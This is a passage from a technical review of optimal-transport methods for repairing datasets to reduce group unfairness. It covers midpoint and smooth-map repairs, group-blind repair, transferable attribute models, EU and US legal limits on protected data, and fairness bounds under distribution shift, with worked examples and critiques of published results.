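The follow-up paper also changes the repair, replacing the kernel and evenly spaced grid with equal mass on the midpoints between neighbouring research records. It computes one coupling between the midpoints of the two groups. As in the grid-based repair, the algorithm picks one of the two nearest points at random, but it then draws a partner for that point from the other group and returns the average of the pair.

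In the earlier example, the test scores are 40, 50 and 60 in group 0 and 50, 60 and 80 in group 1. The midpoints are 45 and 55 in group 0 and 55 and 70 in group 1, and the coupling pairs them in order. The repair treats a group 0 applicant who scored 48 as a 45 with probability 0.7, which gives a repaired score of 50, and as a 55 with probability 0.3, which gives 62.5. A group 0 applicant who scored 58 has no midpoint above, so the analyst needs an extra rule. The highest and lowest research records in each group also fall outside the midpoints, so they need the rule too.

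To test the method on rare groups, Langbridge and colleagues varied the share of one level of $U$ from 2.5 to 50 per cent. The remaining dependence and the damage stayed the same. The design partly explains this, because every subgroup received its full stopping number however rare it was. The measure $E$ also weights each level of $U$ by its frequency, so a bad repair for 2.5 per cent of the population would barely affect it. Separate figures for the rare level would be a better test.

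A version without the stopping rule, which split records in proportion to the subgroups' shares, did worse even when all four subgroups were equally common. In that case, a proportional split of the same total should have done little harm, so this version may have had fewer records overall.

### More fairness at the price of more damage

The main simulation is the test on mixtures of normal distributions in which the grid-based repair did less damage than geometric repair. The mixtures imitate smaller groups hidden within the recorded ones, such as non-white women among women. The four subgroups had shares from 12 to 42 per cent. The older methods received the same total number of records, split in proportion to these shares. The table adds the new method to the earlier results and gives the remaining dependence as a percentage of the original.

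| Repair | Research: dependence left | Research: damage | Archive: dependence left | Archive: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.02% | 0.394 | – | – |
| Grid-based | 1.1% | 0.307 | 1.5% | 0.325 |
| Stopping rule and midpoints | 0.0001% | 0.399 | 0.5% | 0.431 |

On the archive, the published logarithms of the remaining dependence are −5.385 for the new method and −4.229 for the grid-based one. The new method left about a third as much dependence but did a third more damage. Both methods removed more than 98 per cent of the dependence, so for many uses the extra fairness may not justify the extra damage. The simulation changed the research data and the repair at the same time, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the stopping rule.

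A simple case suggests that the grid-based repair's higher remaining dependence explains only part of its lower damage. Suppose two normal groups with the same spread each move a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to their midpoint. The remaining dependence is then proportional to $(1-\lambda)^2$ and the damage to $\lambda^2$. Reducing the remaining dependence from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent therefore raises the damage by about 12 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the simulation. The simulated groups are mixtures, so the comparison is rough, but some of the extra damage probably comes from the repair method itself.

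The damage measure compares each group's distribution before and after the repair, so it ignores what happens to individuals. If a repair swapped scores at random among the members of each group, the damage would be zero, even though the scores would no longer reflect the people they belonged to. The measure is also infinite if a repair moves a group entirely away from its original values, however short the distance. Langbridge and colleagues say that they still have to calibrate the measure against the unrepaired data, so a figure such as 0.431 is useful only for comparing repairs of the same data.

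On the Adult data, the repair covered age, capital gains and capital losses. Each figure is the ratio of $E$ after the repair to $E$ before it, so a figure above 1 means the repair made the data less fair.

| Feature | Geometric, research | New method, research | New method, archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.137 |
| Capital gain | 0.222 | 0.137 | 0.210 |
| Capital loss | 3.106 | 0.564 | 0.302 |

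The new method removed between 70 and 86 per cent of the dependence from the archive. Geometric repair tripled the dependence for capital losses on the records it used. Men and women had nearly the same distribution of capital losses before repair, so $E$ started close to zero and a small increase was enough to triple it. Most people also report no capital loss, and geometric repair can turn some of those zeros into small positive amounts by averaging them with partners' losses.

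The new method's capital-loss ratio was better on the archive than on the research data. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, so these ratios are probably noisy. The table also has no figures for damage or for the grid-based repair, and the paper does not test how a classifier performs on the repaired data.

### A smooth map for every value

De-Diego and colleagues avoid random draws by extending the repair to a single continuous map. *Center-Outward Distribution Functions, Quantiles, Ranks, and Signs in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (2018) introduced the technique to define ranks and quantiles for several features at once. *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications* (De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes, 2021) extended the theory to more general data and proposed the map for fairness repair. De-Diego and colleagues found a faster way to compute the map.

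The map preserves cyclical monotonicity, a property of optimal transport. Let $x_i$ be the research records of one group and $\tilde x_i$ their repaired values. The pairs are cyclically monotone if, for any records numbered $1$ to $k$,

$$\langle\tilde x_1,x_2-x_1\rangle+\langle\tilde x_2,x_3-x_2\rangle+\dots+\langle\tilde x_k,x_1-x_k\rangle\le0,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product. In other words, passing the repaired values around any circle of records would never reduce the total squared distance moved. The construction has two steps:

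1. Give each repaired value a score at every point $x$, $\langle x,\tilde x_j\rangle-\psi_j$, and send $x$ to the repaired value with the highest score. Choose the numbers $\psi_j$ so that each research record goes to its own repaired value.
2. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the highest score at $x$. Replace it with the smoother function

$$\varphi_\varepsilon(x)=\min_z\Big\{\varphi(z)+\frac{\|z-x\|^2}{2\varepsilon}\Big\},$$

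   and use the gradient of $\varphi_\varepsilon$ at $x$ as the repaired value.

A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the map change more gradually, but if $\varepsilon$ is too large, the map no longer sends the research records to their own repaired values. To prevent this, the method uses the gap between the score of each record's own repaired value and the highest score among the other repaired values. It chooses the $\psi_j$ that make the smallest gap as large as possible, and sets $\varepsilon$ to half of that gap.

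The factor of one half is valid when no repaired value is more than 1 away from zero. This holds in the original setting, where the destinations fill a ball of radius 1, but not for most real features. An analyst can centre and rescale the repaired values before building the map and undo both changes afterwards. Without this adjustment, the formula would send all three research scores in the next example to 45.

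In the six-score example, the repair moves group 0's scores of 40, 50 and 60 to 45, 55 and 70. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, these become −1, −0.2 and 1. The smallest lead is 4, so $\varepsilon=2$. With the jumps from step 1 placed midway between the records, the map gives:

| Original score | Repaired score |
|---|---|
| 43 or below | 45 |
| 44 | 51.25 |
| 44.6 to 54.6 | 55 |
| 55 | 57.5 |
| 57 or above | 70 |

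With only three records, the map is close to a staircase. Applicants with 43 and 44.6 are mapped ten points apart, while applicants with 45 and 54 are mapped to the same value. The steps usually get smaller with more records, so this problem is also worst for small groups.

The map also flattens extreme values. De Lara and colleagues note that every output stays within the convex hull of the repaired research values, which for a single feature is their range. An archive applicant who scored 95 therefore receives 70, the same as one who scored 60. This prevents wild extrapolation, but an employer looking for the best few candidates can no longer tell them apart.

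They also proved that the map converges to the true optimal map at almost every point as the samples grow, if the group's values fill a convex region with positive density. Convergence is uniform over any bounded region if the true map is also continuous and the destinations are bounded. The theorem gives no rate, so an analyst cannot use it to work out how many records are enough. Its conditions also rule out features such as capital losses, which are exactly zero for most people.

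### One feature at a time or all together

The smooth map can repair several features together, which matters when the groups differ only in how the features combine. In the earlier example with the groups at opposite corners of a square, only a joint repair had any effect. It moved both groups to (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). With suitable scaling, the smooth map extends that repair to new records, moving a group 0 record at (0.1, 0.8) to (0.1, 0.5).

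| | Grid-based repair | Midpoint repair | Smooth map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs features together | No | No | Yes |
| Gives identical records identical repairs | No | No | Yes |
| Covers values outside the research range | No | No | Yes, but flattens them |
| Holds $U$ fixed in the published tests | Yes | Yes | No |

Estimating a joint map takes more data than repairing each feature separately, because the research data must cover combinations of values as well as each feature's range. If groups are small and there are many features, repairing one feature at a time may be the only practical choice, even though it misses differences in how the features vary together.

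### Tests of the smooth map

De-Diego and colleagues first simulated five features whose averages differed between the groups, and repaired only one of them. In each round of tenfold cross-validation, they repaired the training records by ordinary optimal transport and the test records with the smooth map. They tried three classifiers, each on two groups of 200 and on groups of 200 and 300. The ratio of favourable decisions rose in all six cases, from 0.34–0.56 to 0.66–0.76. Accuracy fell in five of the six, by 2 to 7 percentage points. No ratio reached 0.8, which is unsurprising because four of the five features still differed between groups.

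A second simulation repaired three features together and applied the map to 80 new records, but the paper shows its results only in plots. The published tests therefore do not measure how much repairing features together improves fairness.

The test on real data used 1,000 German credit records, with people aged 25 or under as the disadvantaged group. De-Diego and colleagues repaired the credit amount and compared step 1 alone, both steps, and a hybrid that smooths only the larger amounts, where records are sparse. The table gives the ratio of favourable predictions, with accuracy in brackets.

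| Classifier | No repair | Step 1 only | Both steps | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 (72.1%) | 0.74 (72.9%) | 0.79 (72.4%) | 0.78 (72.5%) |
| Decision tree | 0.89 (71.6%) | 0.89 (72.2%) | 0.79 (72.4%) | 0.88 (72.2%) |
| Gradient boosting | 0.78 (75.7%) | 0.81 (74.7%) | 0.93 (73.7%) | 0.84 (74.0%) |

Full smoothing produced both the largest gain (for gradient boosting) and the largest loss (for the decision tree). The hybrid, which De-Diego and colleagues recommend for these data, changed the ratios by at most 0.06. They conclude that the ratio improved for at least one classifier while accuracy stayed the same. With three classifiers and three versions of the repair, one improvement is weak evidence. The data contain only 190 young people, so each test fold has about 19, and changing one prediction moves their approval rate by about five points.

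The clearest advantage is speed. With 200 research records in each group, repairing 40 new records per group took 0.17 seconds, while solving the transport problem again took 7.4 seconds. Repairing one new record per group took the same time with 20 research records per group as with 200, so these figures probably exclude the time spent on the one-off step of building the map.

Newer methods compute the common distribution for larger datasets. The 2025 method by Montesuma and colleagues starts with points of random noise and moves them until they form the common distribution. These points are new records, so an analyst would still need a coupling to decide where each archive record goes.

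In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, Montesuma (2026) trains a neural network that can move a new record to the common distribution in small steps. The weight on each group is an input to the network, so an analyst could switch between equal weights and population shares without retraining. The method had the best average rank across ten domain adaptation benchmarks and was also applied to three other tasks, including fairness. The benchmark networks had two to four million parameters, which is a lot to fit to a research dataset of a few hundred records.

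## When the archive does not record the protected attribute

The repairs described so far need a value of $S$ for every archive record. An analyst who has those values can design the repair on the archive itself and has little use for research data, so transfer between datasets matters most when the archive lacks $S$, as in the job-application example. Researchers have tried three ways of dealing with the missing values.

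| Approach | What the analyst needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate each person's $S$, then repair as usual | Records with $S$ to learn from | The estimates are mostly right |
| Use one map for everyone | Each group's feature distribution, for instance from a census | The archive is an unbiased sample of that population |
| Train the model so that its predictions do not depend on $S$ | Another dataset that records $S$ | A model of $S$ trained there also works on the analyst's own data |

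### Estimating the attribute

The most direct approach is to predict $S$ from the other features and repair the archive as if the predictions were correct. Anyone whose group is predicted wrongly then gets the other group's correction.

Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 10 and average 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1. The repair adds 5 points to everyone estimated to be in group 0 and subtracts 5 from everyone estimated to be in group 1. If the estimated group is wrong for a share $e$ of each group, the averages become $50+5(1-2e)$ and $60-5(1-2e)$, which leaves a gap of $20e$ points. With one error in ten, the gap is 2 points, and each misclassified person's score is 10 points away from its correct repaired value. If half the estimates are wrong, the repair does not change the gap.

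The result is worse if the analyst also designs the repair on the estimated groups. With one error in ten and groups of equal size, the estimated groups are only 8 points apart, so the repair moves each 4 points toward the other. This leaves a true gap of 3.6 points, though a check on the estimated groups would show none.

The people an estimator misclassifies are those who look like the other group, so these errors are not random. Suppose the analyst has only the test score. For two equally large groups, the best rule assigns everyone below 55 to group 0 and misclassifies 31 per cent of people. The repair then adds 5 points to every score below 55 and takes 5 from every score above it. With a pass mark of 55, an applicant who scored 52 passes with 57 and one who scored 58 fails with 53. The pass rates of groups 0 and 1 move only from 31 and 69 per cent to 35 and 65 per cent.

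Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, prove a general limit on the harm from wrong estimates. They measure dependence between two variables as the Wasserstein distance between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. For a yes-or-no decision $\hat Y$ and two equally large groups, one version of this measure is simply the gap in selection rates. If $\hat S$ is the estimate of $S$, that version satisfies

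$$I_W(\hat Y,S)\le I_W(\hat Y,\hat S)+4\Pr(\hat S\neq S).$$

If 5 per cent of the group estimates are wrong, the true gap in pass rates can be up to 20 points larger than the gap between the estimated groups. When the groups are the same size and have the same misclassification rate, direct counting lowers this limit to 10 points, which the following example reaches. Suppose each group has 500 people, 25 of whom are misclassified, and 200 people pass in each estimated group. If all 25 misclassified members of group 1 pass and none of those from group 0 do, the true pass rates are 45 per cent for group 1 and 35 per cent for group 0. The ratio of pass rates is 1 for the estimated groups but 0.78 for the true groups, which fails the four-fifths rule.

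Errors in the estimated protected attribute affect rare groups most. If a group makes up 500 of 10,000 people and the estimate is wrong for 5 per cent of each group, the estimated group contains 475 of its real members and 475 people from the majority.

In the example where the analyst had only the score, everyone with the same score received the same correction. The procedure applied a single map to the whole archive, although nobody had chosen that map with fairness in mind.

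### One map for everyone

Zhou and Mareček (2023) deliberately use a single map in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*. They credit Anthony Quinn and Robert Shorten, two of the researchers behind the archive repair, with the idea of taking group distributions from a separate dataset. The analyst learns how common each feature value is within each group, but never learns anyone's $S$. These figures might come from a census or from a sandbox, where a regulator lets a developer use sensitive data under supervision.

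The map comes from a coupling $\gamma$ between the archive's distribution $P$ and a common distribution $Q$, which here need not lie midway between the groups. The condition that makes it fair follows in four steps:

1. The map sends a share $\gamma_{ij}/P_i$ of the records at value $i$ to value $j$. Because it is blind to $S$, the share is the same in both groups.
2. Let $P_i^{(s)}$ be the share of group $s$ at value $i$. After the repair, the share of group $s$ at value $j$ is $\sum_i P_i^{(s)}\gamma_{ij}/P_i$.
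3. Subtracting group 1's share from group 0's gives $\sum_i \gamma_{ij}V_i$, where

$$V_i=\frac{P_i^{(0)}-P_i^{(1)}}{P_i}.$$

4. A total repair, which gives both groups the same distribution, therefore requires $\sum_i\gamma_{ij}V_i=0$ for every $j$, or $\gamma^\top V=0$.

If group 0 makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the archive and a share $p_i$ of the people at value $i$, then $V_i=(p_i-\pi_0)/\big(\pi_0(1-\pi_0)\big)$, which is positive where group 0 is over-represented and negative where it is under-represented. Under the condition, the people assigned to each new value must come from a mixture of old values in which group 0 has exactly its overall share, $\pi_0$.

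At least one coupling always satisfies this, since $\sum_iP_iV_i=0$. For example, the proportional coupling $\gamma_{ij}=P_iQ_j$ gives everyone the same probability of receiving each new value, whatever their old one. Both groups then have the same distribution of new values, but the feature becomes useless.

Zhou and Mareček illustrate the condition with six people and two values, here called low and high.

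| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 1 person | 2 people |
| Group 1 | 2 people | 1 person |
| $V$ | −2/3 | 2/3 |

Let $Q$ also put half the people at each value, and let $k$ be the share of people who keep their value. The difference between the groups at the low value is then $(1-2k)/3$. Its size stays at one third if everyone keeps their value, and it is zero only if $k=\tfrac12$. In that case, each person has to be split into two half-weight copies, one low and one high, so low scorers and high scorers have identical repaired records.

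The same happens with any two-valued feature whose distribution differs between the groups. For each new value $j$, the condition gives $\gamma_{1j}V_1=-\gamma_{2j}V_2$, and $P_1V_1=-P_2V_2$ holds by definition. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $\gamma_{1j}/\gamma_{2j}=P_1/P_2$, so the coupling has to be the proportional one. A total group-blind repair of such a feature, for example whether someone has a degree, is therefore equivalent to deleting it.

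A repair with access to $S$ would move the data much less. It would pair the six people by rank, leave the lowest in each group low and the highest high, and move the middle two halfway between.

Much of the information loss in Zhou and Mareček's example, which they call trivial, remains when there are more values. Suppose scores of 40, 50 and 60 have shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent in group 0 and 20, 30 and 50 per cent in group 1, and the groups are equally large. $V$ is then zero at 50 and equal and opposite at 40 and 60. Every new value has to receive the same mass from 40 as from 60, so the new values can separate people who scored 50 from the rest but cannot distinguish the lowest scores from the highest.

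In general, $V$ averages to zero among people with the same repaired value, so nothing computed from the repaired feature can correlate with $V$. When the groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, $V$ is nearly a straight line in the score. If the groups are also equally large and their means are one standard deviation apart, the correlation between original and repaired scores can be at most about 0.14. A blind map can keep only information that has little to do with group membership, and a test score on which the groups differ contains little such information.

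The loss does come with a legal benefit. If the analyst knows the groups and the repair adds 5 points in group 0 and subtracts 5 in group 1, two people who both scored 60 end with 65 and 55. A group-blind map gives them the same set of repaired values, which avoids the legal difficulty of correcting people differently by race or sex.

#### Allowing some difference to remain

Because a total repair destroys so much, Zhou and Mareček also define a partial one, which lets the groups differ slightly at each new value:

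$$-\Theta_j\le\sum_i\gamma_{ij}V_i\le\Theta_j .$$

The total variation distance between the repaired groups is then at most half the sum of the $\Theta_j$. In the six-person example, $\Theta_j=0.1$ lets 65 per cent of people keep their value, and the difference between the groups falls from 33 points to 10. This bound grows with the number of values as well as with $\Theta$. With 41 possible scores, $\Theta_j=0.001$ limits the gap in selection rates to about 2 points, but $\Theta_j=0.01$ limits it only to about 20.

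To find the coupling, they add this constraint to entropic optimal transport. The algorithm starts from $e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, as Sinkhorn's does, and scales the rows and columns to their correct totals. In each column where $\sum_i\gamma_{ij}V_i$ lies outside the limits, it then multiplies the entries by $e^{-V_i\nu_j}$, choosing $\nu_j$ to bring the sum back to the nearest limit. It repeats these steps, with a correction that carries earlier adjustments forward, and converges to the unique best coupling if every feature value occurs in the archive.

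Very strict limits make some entries so small or so large that the computer stores them as zero or infinity. The researchers stopped the algorithm when it divided by zero, discarded test rounds with infinite entries, and recommend a limit such as 0.01 or 0.001 for each value.

The analyst chooses the common distribution $Q$, and this choice can bring the method close to domain adaptation. Zhou and Mareček describe a school that has set its admission mark using years of old exam scores. A new exam format lowers everyone's scores, and disadvantaged applicants' scores fall most. If $Q$ is the distribution of the old scores, one map both adapts the new scores to the old pass mark and aligns the groups. As in the older transport methods that JDOT replaced, the map matches only inputs, without using outcome labels.

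#### The experiments

The simulation had 10,000 scores, 70 per cent from a group averaging −10 and the rest from a group averaging 1. Ordinary transport to the common distribution left the groups visibly separated, and the gap shrank as $\Theta$ approached zero.

For the tests on real data, the researchers trained a random forest on unrepaired records and repaired the test records with $\Theta_j=0.001$. They adjusted only features whose total variation distance between groups was above 0.1. On the Adult income data, these features were age and working hours when the protected attribute was sex, and education and working hours when it was race. On COMPAS, a set of 6,172 criminal defendants with a record of who reoffended, the adjusted features were the number of prior offences and being over 45.

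Zhou and Mareček report their results as bar charts without numerical values. The repair raised the ratio of favourable predictions about as much as a method that learns fair representations did, with less variation between test rounds and a fairly small loss of accuracy. On the Adult data, it helped less for sex than for race. Zhou and Mareček traced this to education, which strongly influences the random forest's predictions but which they had not adjusted for sex. When they adjusted education and dropped working hours, the ratio improved and accuracy fell. Part of the improvement came from dropping working hours, which raised the ratio even without the repair.

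The results are hard to interpret because of how predictions were assigned. A record split into weighted copies received a favourable prediction if copies with at least 5 per cent of its weight did. With such a low threshold, spreading records across more copies increases the number of favourable predictions, which may explain part of the gain.

More importantly, the researchers had no census figures and computed $V$ from the protected attributes in the same data they were repairing, so the experiments did not test whether figures from another source describe the archive well enough. An analyst can partly check this without knowing anyone's $S$. If the figures do describe the archive well enough, its distribution $P$ must be a mixture of the two group distributions, and no choice of group sizes will reproduce $P$ if the archive is very different.

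The method also handles only two groups, and it does not hold an unprotected attribute such as education fixed. An analyst could build a separate map for each level of education, but would need group distributions at each level. Repairing several features jointly multiplies the number of value combinations, so the researchers reduced age and working hours to five bands each.

### Borrowing a model of the attribute

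Leteno and colleagues change the model and leave the data alone. They want a text classifier whose predictions do not depend on, say, gender, when nobody has recorded the gender of the people in its training texts. Their method uses a second dataset, the source domain, whose texts come with the attribute but may concern something quite different:

1. Train a small network on the source domain to predict the attribute from a text, then freeze it.
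2. Train a second network, the classifier, on the target domain to predict the label that matters, such as a person's occupation.
3. Add a penalty for dependence between the hidden layers of the two networks. The classifier minimises its usual loss plus $\beta\,I_W(Z_y,Z_a)$, where $Z_y$ and $Z_a$ are its own hidden values and those of the attribute model.
4. Keep only the classifier, which needs no protected attribute when in use.

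A third network, the critic, estimates the penalty. It receives pairs of hidden values, some taken from the same text and others from texts matched at random, and learns to score the two kinds as differently as it can. If the hidden layers were independent, both kinds of pairs would have the same distribution.

The tests used two datasets. One contains short online biographies, each labelled with one of 28 occupations, with gender as the protected attribute. The other contains tweets labelled as positive or negative in sentiment, with dialect as a stand-in for ethnicity. The fairness score compares how often the classifier is right for each group within each class, and 100 means no difference. For biographies, the method raised fairness from 85.1 to 89.0 and left accuracy at about 82 per cent. For tweets, it raised fairness from 61.2 to 91.4 and accuracy from 72.3 to 75.2 per cent.

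In those tests, the attribute model learned from the same kind of text. The researchers also trained it on other sources and applied the method to the biographies.

| Source of the attribute model | Its accuracy on biographies | Classifier accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | – | 82.3% | 85.1 |
| 1 per cent of the biographies | 99.0% | 82.4% | 89.0 |
| 8,640 synthetic sentences | 98.1% | 82.2% | 88.9 |
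| 2,700 generated descriptions of people | 98.4% | 82.4% | 88.9 |
| Same descriptions, gendered words removed | 75.3% | 82.5% | 86.8 |
| Same, with domain adaptation | 98.0% | 82.4% | 88.7 |

Gender was easy to transfer because words such as "she" mean the same in the source descriptions and the target biographies. Removing gendered words from the descriptions made them much less like the biographies, and the attribute model's accuracy then varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Adaptation recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. It adds $\eta$ times the Wasserstein distance between the hidden values of source and target texts to the attribute model's training loss.

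This does transfer fairness information between datasets, but it aligns only inputs, as the methods before JDOT did. The theory assumes covariate shift and adds the usual terms for the distance between domains and for the best common predictor, so the earlier warnings about wrong matches apply to $S$ as well. Fairness also varied with $\eta$, from 88.7 at $\eta=1$ to 87.4 at 0.5 and 87.2 at 2. The published attribute accuracies are the best each setting reached on the target, and an analyst without target attributes could not identify that point.

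Leteno and colleagues also tried a simpler method, using the attribute model's yes-or-no estimates in the penalty instead of its hidden values. On the biographies, fairness was 87.5 with the estimates and 89.0 with the hidden values. On the tweets, the estimates gave only 65.0, little better than no correction. The attribute model was right for 99 per cent of the biographies but only 88.5 per cent of the tweets, so errors in the estimates may explain the difference. Hidden values also keep some information about the model's uncertainty, which yes-or-no estimates discard.

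After the correction, a new network trained on the classifier's hidden layer could still recover gender for 96.5 per cent of the biographies, compared with 98.0 per cent before. Increasing $\beta$ from 1 to 100 reduced this to 77.7 per cent, but accuracy and fairness both fell by about a point. The method produces one fairer classifier, so anyone who trains a different model on the same texts has to apply the penalty again, whereas an archive repair is meant to serve any later model.

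### What the law allows

European and American rules both restrict who may collect $S$, so they affect which of these approaches an analyst can use.

In the European Union, racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and a few other characteristics are special categories of personal data, while sex and age are not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and inserted Article 4a, which replaces the earlier Article 10(5). It lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories "exceptionally" and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. All of these conditions apply:

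- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, with up-to-date security and pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
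- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary.

Article 4a extends the same permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, without obliging them to look for bias. According to its preamble, the article should apply from the AI Act's general date of application. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives that date as 2 August 2026, so the permission should already be available. The rules for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

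The first condition favours approaches that avoid individual attributes. If synthetic sentences work as well as real biographies, as they did for Leteno and colleagues, a provider will struggle to argue that it needs the real ones. Deletion also affects the archive repair. A grid-based repair stores only group shares and couplings, which could probably be kept after the research data are deleted, but the smooth map stores individual research values.

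The rules are stricter for American lenders. Under Regulation B, according to the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* guidance for bank examiners, a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless a rule requires it or an exception applies. One exception is a self-test, in which a lender checks its own compliance. The lender must tell applicants why it is asking and that they need not answer, so the data come only from volunteers. A group-blind map would let the lender avoid asking, but the census tables it could draw on cover features such as income and education, not an applicant's credit history.

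## When the second population differs from the first

The archive repair assumes that the research data and the archive come from the same distribution. Suppose test scores in the research data average 40 in group 0 and 50 in group 1. The repair brings both averages to 45 by adding 5 points to every score in group 0 and subtracting 5 from every score in group 1. In the archive, however, group 0 averages 45 and group 1 averages 50. The same repair raises group 0's average to 50 and lowers group 1's to 45, so the 5-point gap now favours group 0 instead of group 1.

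The dependence measure $E$ ignores the direction of a gap, so the reversal does not change it. With a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, $E$ is 0.125 before and after the repair. With a pass mark of 47.5, the repair changes the pass rates of groups 0 and 1 from 40 and 60 per cent to 60 and 40 per cent. In general, this repair leaves a gap equal to the archive's gap minus the research data's gap. The remaining gap is larger than the archive's original gap if the research gap was more than twice the archive gap, or if it ran in the other direction.

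If one group becomes more common but its scores keep the same distribution, the repair still works, because each group's correction depends only on the groups' score distributions. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define fairness as stability under this kind of change. If a model approves 80 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1, its overall approval rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent as group 1's share of the population rises from zero to one. The overall rate stays constant only if both groups have the same approval rate, which is demographic parity. They call changes in group shares the main cause of bias in deployed models, but the problem in the opening example arises without any such change.

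A drift that affects everyone equally is harmless only if the groups have the same spread. Suppose group 0 has mean 40 and standard deviation 10, and group 1 has mean 50 and standard deviation 20. The common distribution has mean 45 and standard deviation 15, so the repair multiplies each score's distance from its group mean by 1.5 in group 0 and by 0.75 in group 1. If every score in the archive is 5 points higher, the repaired averages are 52.5 and 48.75, which leaves a gap of 3.75 points between the groups.

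The triangle inequality for the Wasserstein distance gives a limit on the damage. Let $T_s$ be the repair for group $s$, and let $L_s$ be the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two scores. If $\mu_s$ and $\mu'_s$ are the group's distributions in the research data and the archive, and $T_s\mu_s$ is the distribution after the repair, then

$$W_1(T_0\mu'_0,T_1\mu'_1)\le W_1(T_0\mu_0,T_1\mu_1)+L_0W_1(\mu_0,\mu'_0)+L_1W_1(\mu_1,\mu'_1).$$

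In the opening example the right-hand side is $0+5+0=5$, which equals the actual gap. In the example with unequal spreads it is 11.25, three times the actual gap, because the bound ignores that both groups moved in the same direction. The stretching factors also matter. The smooth map built earlier from six scores is nearly a staircase, with slopes of about 6 on its steep parts, so a drift of one point could change some repaired scores by about six.

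### What a joint alignment would need

The bound shows that an analyst would have to know how far each group has moved, which an archive without protected attributes does not record. Suppose the two groups are equally common in the research data, and the archive's overall average is 47.5. The groups may still be equally common but have averages of 45 and 50, in which case the repair reverses the gap. Or the averages may still be 40 and 50 while group 0 has shrunk to a quarter of the population, in which case the repair works perfectly. The overall standard deviation would be 10.3 in the first case and 10.9 in the second, but a small change in the spread within groups would hide this difference.

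JDOT deals with differences between datasets by aligning inputs and labels together. A fairness version would have to align the features $X$, the outcome $Y$ and the protected attribute $S$.

| | Research data | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Recorded | Recorded |
| Protected attribute | Recorded | Usually missing |
| Outcome | Often recorded | Missing for undecided cases |

Following JDOT, an analyst could put predictions in place of whatever is missing. The cost of matching a research record $i$ with an archive record $j$ would then be

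$$\alpha\,d(x_i,x'_j)+L\big(y_i,f(x'_j)\big)+\eta\,\mathbf 1\big[s_i\neq h(x'_j)\big],$$

where $f$ predicts the outcome, $h$ predicts the protected attribute, $\eta$ is the cost of matching people from different groups, and the last factor is 1 if the groups differ and 0 otherwise.

The result is right only if each combination of group and outcome in the research data is matched to the same combination in the archive. With two groups and two outcomes, there are four matches. As in ordinary JDOT, unequal frequencies or bad starting predictors can make any of them wrong.

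Existing methods align only part of this, and they need more information about the second population than such an archive contains.

### A bound on transferred fairness

Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, asked how unfair a classifier can become on a target domain if it is fair on the source. Their running example is a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. They compare groups by false positive rate, the share of low-income people whom the model wrongly predicts to have a high income. They call equal false positive rates "equality of opportunity", a name other researchers usually give to equal true positive rates, where the true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the model identifies correctly.

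Let $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_t$ be the gaps between the two groups' false positive rates on the source and the target. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Delta_t\le\Delta_s+\tfrac12 d_0+\tfrac12 d_1+8\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\lambda_0+\lambda_1.$$

The distances $d_0$ and $d_1$ compare low-income people in the source with low-income people in the target, separately for each group. Two classifiers of the chosen type may disagree on a larger share of people in one sample than in the other. Each distance is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers. Each sample contains $m$ people, and $v$ measures the complexity of the classifier type. The $\lambda$ terms are the errors of the best common predictor on the same people.

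The target gap is at most the source gap plus the change in each group's false positive rate. Each change is a difference in the share of people for whom the model predicts a high income, so it is at most half the corresponding distance.

The $\lambda$ terms, which cause trouble for JDOT, are zero here because a predictor that never predicts a high income makes no mistakes on low-income people in either domain, so it can serve as the common predictor. This does not work for equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. Its bound has four distances, one for each combination of group and outcome, and requires a predictor that is accurate on all four combinations.

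The fairness bound also gives both groups equal weight. If a group that makes up 5 per cent of the data changes completely, no region's share of the whole dataset changes by more than 5 percentage points, so a method that aligns whole datasets may barely correct for the change. The same change can add 100 percentage points to the bound.

The square-root term makes the bound useless as a numerical guarantee for most datasets. Straight-line classifiers on two features have $v=3$. With 1,000 people in each sample and 95 per cent confidence, the term is then about 1.8, although no gap can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 requires more than half a million people per sample. Schumann and colleagues left the term out when they plotted the bound against simulated results, reasoning that it is small for large samples and simple classifiers.

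The simulation had 900 points from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The researchers varied the positions of the minority's two outcome classes in the target data and left the majority unchanged. When the classes stayed in place, fairness carried over from the source to the target. When they swapped places, a classifier trained on the source had a false positive rate of almost 0 per cent for the majority and almost 100 per cent for the minority.

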